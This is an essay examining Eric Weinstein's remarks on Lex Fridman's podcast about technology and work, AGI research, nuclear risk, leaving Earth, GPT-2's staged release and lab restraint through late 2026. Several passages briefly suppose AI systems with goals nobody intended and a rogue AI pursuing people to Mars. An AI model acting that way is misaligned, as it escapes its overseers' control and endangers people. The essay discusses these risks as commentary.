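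Weinstein argues that employers pay people roughly what their work adds, which economists call its marginal product. He says technology may push the value of that work below what an ordinary family needs, through no fault of the worker, and that advice to try harder is then useless. He remembered looking down from his Manhattan office when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and wondering who would tell all those people to show up for work if the financial system no longer gave them a reason. He blamed capitalists more than socialists because capitalists had been too slow to protect their own system.

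This is why he wanted to couple hyper-capitalism to hyper-socialism. The capitalist half, which is fairly clear, would let the most productive people "create wonders" and stop burdening them with extra requirements. He barely described the socialist half. When Fridman asked about a universal basic income, Weinstein neither endorsed nor rejected it. He did not say who would pay, how much, or what besides money would give people the sense of purpose he thought they needed. His diagnosis has held up reasonably well, but he did not propose a policy in episode 16 that could be tested.

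### Toys and orchards

In episode 88, after answering Fridman's complaint about "little toys", Weinstein contrasted AI researchers' choice to work on a component with his own route into physics, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast captions. As a student, he found a mysterious line at the beginning of a mathematics book, asked his whole department about it and decided that everyone's explanation was wrong. He thought he had seen a way in that others had missed, so he did not need to settle for a component.

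The comparison between AGI and a theory of everything is weaker than it looks, because a system with only some of general intelligence can still do useful work, such as translating a letter, while half a theory of everything may be useless if it contradicts the other half. Weinstein's reply is also hard to reconcile with what he had said a year earlier. If AGI arrives by degrees, some of those toys are steps toward it. Next-word prediction looked like a component in 2020, and scaling it up, with further training, improved general ability more than any theory of intelligence did. Weinstein was right that nobody knew how to work on AGI directly, but Fridman was wrong to suppose that researchers had to.

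In episode 163, Weinstein complained about universities and said that people with money no longer built anything new. Fridman pushed back by citing DeepMind and OpenAI, which had been pursuing AGI openly for years. He said AGI had once been a radical thing to talk about, and these two companies had made it acceptable. Weinstein answered that institutions treat innovation like dessert, something they may have once they have solved their other problems. He did not say how close he thought either company was to AGI. Earlier in the episode he had said he was tired of "the typical AGI morality conversation", and later he regretted that they were not discussing neural nets, but the episode ended without that discussion.

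Weinstein's most hopeful image of progress, from episode 134 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, is of unexplored orchards. He thought it was foolish to argue about whether science has picked all the low-hanging fruit, because the people arguing were all standing in one orchard. In the wording of The Portal Wiki's *New Orchards*, they "don't think in terms of orchards". He thought other orchards probably had plenty of low fruit, and that the "digital orchard" had been less stagnant than others, such as chemistry. Fridman said his own orchard was robots "in everybody's homes", which he expected to change everything. They disagreed about how many explorers are needed. Fridman thought a few would be enough, while Weinstein imagined an ant that comes home with news of food and is told it had no authority to look.

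AI did very well in digital domains, but the robots Fridman discussed did not arrive as quickly. In December 2026, ordinary homes that have a robot usually have a vacuum cleaner. A robot learning to clear a table cannot practice millions of times overnight, as a program can by playing a game against itself, and its mistakes break real plates.

Advances in computing have also started to produce results in other fields. A few months before episode 163, DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Weinstein told Fridman he was excited by the thought of Art Tatum, the jazz pianist, "trying to figure out what the neural nets figured out about protein folding". He meant that science had missed out on a great deal of Black American talent, but he was also describing a new kind of job, in which a person starts with a machine's answer and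 tries to understand it. Anyone who wants to know *why* the Riemann hypothesis is true is now in that position.

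## Whether AI threatens humanity and whether researchers should hold back

In the captions of episode 16 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Weinstein did not give a plain yes or no about whether superintelligence worried him. He interrupted to say that machines already were and were not more intelligent than people, which was fair enough in 2019 but did not address machines that nobody had built yet.

Weinstein thought some of the worry about AI came from human needs, because people have always feared the golem. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that somebody brings to life, and in a famous version from Prague it runs out of control. He did not dismiss the danger because the fear was old, though a fear that old could mean people are fitting a new machine into a story they already know.

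Weinstein then said that, on a timescale of 300 to 500 years, the whole context of our lives was "almost certainly coming to an end", though he didn't mean that nobody would survive. He said people could sensibly hope to live on only three rocks (Earth, the moon and Mars) and still used violence to settle disputes that nobody could arbitrate. He knew of no plan for dealing with that.

Weinstein declined to rank AI above nuclear war or gene drives as a threat. He thought all these dangers arose because people have very impressive "toys" without the wisdom to go with them. This explanation suits nuclear weapons better than AI. A nuclear war usually needs somebody to order it, so wiser leaders would make one less likely. Wise and careful AI researchers might decide to wait, but if they went ahead, they could still build a system with goals they didn't intend, because nobody knows a reliable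 way to check.

### The great nap

Weinstein said the great mystery of the era was that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He allowed that people had become slightly wiser, since even some very bad leaders had avoided doing anything irreversible, but he mostly thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from this. When Donald Trump and North Korea traded threats on Twitter, people assumed it was posturing, a habit he called "video game mode". He had even proposed resuming above-ground nuclear tests so that people would feel what the weapons could do. That would be dangerous, because fallout from such tests was a main reason for the 1963 treaty against them. He also mentioned *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, which frightened many viewers without exposing anyone to fallout.

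In episode 88 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Weinstein called these 75 years the "great nap". Fridman took this to mean a lack of global tragedy, but Weinstein corrected him, saying it was a lack of *realized* tragedy, since the hydrogen bomb arrived during the nap.

This is also his objection to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over history. Weinstein uses the distinction in physics between kinetic energy, which is the energy of motion, and potential energy, which is stored, like that of a boulder at the top of a hill. He says that Pinker counts the kinetic part, such as wars, and leaves out the potential part, such as unused warheads. By that count, things would appear to keep improving until the weapons were used.

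Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 47% for 75 years but less than 1% for 500. So even a world almost certain to have a nuclear war eventually would have about an even chance of going as long without one as ours has since 1945. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one for 500 years would be about 61%. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and it could change over time.

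Pinker, who discusses nuclear weapons at length in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), can answer that the world's arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 14,000 in 2019. Weinstein's claim that destructive potential has "skyrocketed" is true if one counts from 1945 but, for warheads, not if one counts from 1986. His added point that people had come to depend on electronic systems and were more vulnerable to disruption is stronger. It also applies more directly to AI, which can do damage through a hospital's computers without any weapon.

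Fridman asked whether only a tragedy could wake people up. Weinstein said good news could do it too, if it came all at once, as the moon landing did. HIV had gone from a death sentence to something people could live with for a long time, and he wished this had happened "on a Wednesday", so that everybody would have noticed. He did not apply the idea to AI, but if AGI arrives gradually, as he believes, there may be no single moment when people wake up.

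He also doubted that the right people would be in charge when they did. In a peacetime army, he said, a general can rise by learning how the judges score war games, which may be quite different from learning to win wars.

### Leaving Earth

In episode 134 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Weinstein what battle was worth fighting, and Weinstein answered, "It's time to leave." He said the coronavirus had just shown what it means to have one connected planet, with no separate experiments running elsewhere. He warned that it would be worse when the problem was fusion devices instead of a virus.

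The case for leaving Earth is diversification. If two settlements each have an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing both is 1%, but it is still 10% if the same event would destroy both. Weinstein thought Mars, the moon and even Saturn's moon Titan offered too little diversification, and in episode 88 he said that Elon Musk, with his rockets, was not taking enough risk. He wanted people to reach distant worlds, which he thought required new physics.

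In episode 16 he described this as finding out whether anyone could break Einstein's speed limit. In episode 163 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he complained that people always assumed he meant travelling faster than light, when the right theory might not describe travel in those terms. He hoped Geometric Unity would point the way, but admitted that it could be correct and still give engineers nothing new to do.

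The obvious alternative is to make people wiser. Weinstein called a "wisdom project" of Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about catastrophic risks, more down to earth, but he thought physics had better odds. As evidence, he cited the progress from the Wright brothers to pictures from the surface of Titan "in less than a century" (it took slightly longer, from 1903 to 2005). But those engineers worked within laws of physics that allowed what they were attempting, so their success is weak evidence about whether undiscovered laws allow more.

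In episode 163, Weinstein himself gave an argument against the plan. He said that if escape is possible, some civilizations elsewhere would have managed it soon enough after unlocking the power of the atom and the cell, and somebody should be here by now. He left open that they might be able to observe us without coming, but the lack of obvious visitors still counts somewhat against his hope.

Leaving Earth would protect people much less from AI than from bombs or germs. Fallout could not reach Mars, but software could arrive by radio in three to 22 minutes, and settlers who depended on machines for their air would probably bring AI with them. A superintelligence could also build its own ships to follow them. Maureen Dowd reported in *Vanity Fair* in 2017 that Musk had described Mars to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a refuge from rogue AI, and that Hassabis had replied that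 the AI would follow people there.

New physics would not change this, because AI could use it too. Given what AI did in mathematics in 2026, it might well find the new physics first. A distant settlement would still be useful against a smaller disaster, such as an epidemic engineered with AI's help.

### GPT-2 and the case for silence

Weinstein told Fridman in episode 16 that whenever he described something like artificial outtelligence, he worried that talking about it might bring it into being. This reminded Fridman of GPT-2, which OpenAI was withholding. Weinstein said he was delighted to hear that, but that OpenAI would end up releasing GPT-2.

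They did so within eight months. In February 2019 OpenAI had published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the middle two in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then others faced the same choice. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had built his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, of Brown University, published their copy, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. Leahy's decision shows that individuals do hold things back, but this may achieve little if others publish, as Gokaslan and Cohen did. The harm from GPT-2 turned out to be modest, so the episode is a poor guide to what would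 happen with a model that could do serious damage.

Fridman preferred "technology preventing tech", meaning more innovation to counter the bad effects of innovation. This works when defence is cheap and arrives in time, as with spam filters. But decades of work on missile defence have not produced a shield that anyone would trust against a large nuclear attack.

Weinstein answered that some people had held their discoveries back and died poorer for it, and "we don't even know their names". He thought that having the smartest people show off their intelligence through what they built might be "a terminal process". He brought up a letter to the physicist Leo Szilard from Edward Teller, a fellow physicist who later championed the hydrogen bomb. Weinstein said that many people see Teller as a monster, but that the letter showed very advanced moral thinking about humanity's slim chance of survival.

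Teller wrote it on July 2, 1945, two weeks before the first atomic test, to explain why he would not help Szilard gather signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan. He wrote that any slim chance of survival lay in getting rid of wars, but he doubted that any one weapon could be outlawed. He thought that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He also wanted less secrecy, because he thought that the scientists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb and that the public therefore needed the facts.

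The letter is therefore a strange choice to support keeping quiet. It better fits Weinstein's next remark, that too few people feel in their gut what they are playing with when they work on technical problems. Teller wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, but he kept working, which suggests that feeling the danger is not enough to make a researcher stop.

*The Bridge on the River Kwai* is a better example. In the 1957 film, a British colonel in a Japanese prison camp tries to restore his men's discipline and pride by having them build an excellent railway bridge for their captors. He becomes so attached to the bridge that he tries to stop Allied commandos from blowing it up. An AI researcher who enjoys making a model better at its task could similarly lose sight of what the model is for, without being stupid or wicked.

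Fridman said he was starting to question the open discussion of ideas in AI. Weinstein said he could make a decent case either way, because people might need to talk about the danger and concentrate on containing it, or they might need to stop talking and hope that very few were capable of creating it. Fridman doubted that silence could work. He said that if Newton had kept quiet about calculus, somebody else would have produced it, and he wondered how small the group capable of creating dangerous AI was.

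Weinstein replied that some researchers live in countries that do not want outsiders to know how far they have got, and that they are very disciplined about secrecy. He strengthened Fridman's example by pointing out that a school in Kerala, in southern India, had come close to calculus independently. He said Newton could not have held calculus back, and added, "I don't really believe that we have an ability to hold it back".

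He may have conceded too much. The Kerala mathematicians found their infinite series more than two centuries before Newton, and historians have no good evidence that the results reached Europe in that time. An inevitable discovery can still come much later in one place than in another, and a delay is worth having if people use the time. Calculus also needs only something to write with, whereas the largest AI models need enormous numbers of specialized chips, which few companies can make and governments could track.

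Weinstein would probably have doubted the governments. In episode 163 he recalled complaining to Michael Teitelbaum, formerly of the Sloan Foundation, that two branches of the US government wanted opposite things. Teitelbaum asked why he thought the people in those offices had ever coordinated.

In episode 16, Weinstein fell back on the modest suggestion that researchers could spend more of their time considering what would happen if they succeeded, rather than trying to succeed and hoping to contain things later. A laboratory could start doing this without secrecy or a treaty, and without waiting for its rivals. The suggestion leaves open what researchers should do if they do not like the answer.

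Weinstein himself kept some dangerous ideas private but planned to release others. He told Fridman that he knew of several ways to cause havoc that he never discussed in public, and that people had been safe from them mainly because those who wished to do harm were unimaginative. A capable AI model could supply the ideas they lack. Yet he said in episode 163 that he would release whatever theory of physics he had, and that he expected the Chinese government to learn of it at the same time as his own. He hoped this theory would open up powers nobody could yet conceive of. In the same conversation he said that free speech for ideas is meant to be dangerous and that people will die as a result of it. It is hard to see why this argument should protect ideas about physics and politics but not AI.

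### Whether better platforms would help

Fridman again showed his faith in technology in episode 134, this time over social media. He believed somebody could build a better Twitter that rewarded trolls for behaving well, because he thought most of them were after an easy thrill and deep down wanted to stop. Weinstein thought a successor could improve on Twitter but not solve most of its problems, because "the problem is us".

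Weinstein told a story that he thought came from *Maximum City*, a book about Bombay. A contract killer explains that his victims make a mistake when they plead for their lives by mentioning their children, because killers tend to have terrible relationships with their own parents. Weinstein said there was a minus sign in front of the plea. An incentive that works on most people may have the opposite effect on a few, and a designer cannot easily tell who they are. Fridman answered that this was only a hypothesis and offered a different one, that there is good even in the darkest people.

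In episode 163, Weinstein focused less on human nature and more on the reach of modern communication. He photographed Fridman and posted the picture to just under half a million accounts around the world. He said that speech used to be local and to meet friction, and that there was "no known solution" for so many people being able to speak to the whole planet at once.

But a designer can put some friction back. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting people pass on a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time, and it soon reported a 70% fall in such forwards. The change does not reform anybody, and a few people still enjoy doing harm. But it suggests that Fridman was right about more than Weinstein allowed, since a platform can limit how far people's worst behaviour spreads.

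### Restraint in late 2026

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI did with GPT-2. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI do what people intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse were better.

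The release pause resembles the GPT-2 decision. The training delay is closer to Weinstein's fallback, because it sets aside time to prepare for success before the model exists. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

A longer delay would probably need several companies to act together. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. In 2019 Weinstein and Fridman discussed whether researchers could keep quiet and whether rivals would overtake them, but not whether the rivals might be willing to stop too. Even willing companies might not be legally free to stop together. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers had sued four AI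 companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors.

None of this would do much about the danger Weinstein had singled out as his own concern. The chatbots he discussed with Avi Loeb in 2025 were already in use, and delaying the next model would not withdraw them.
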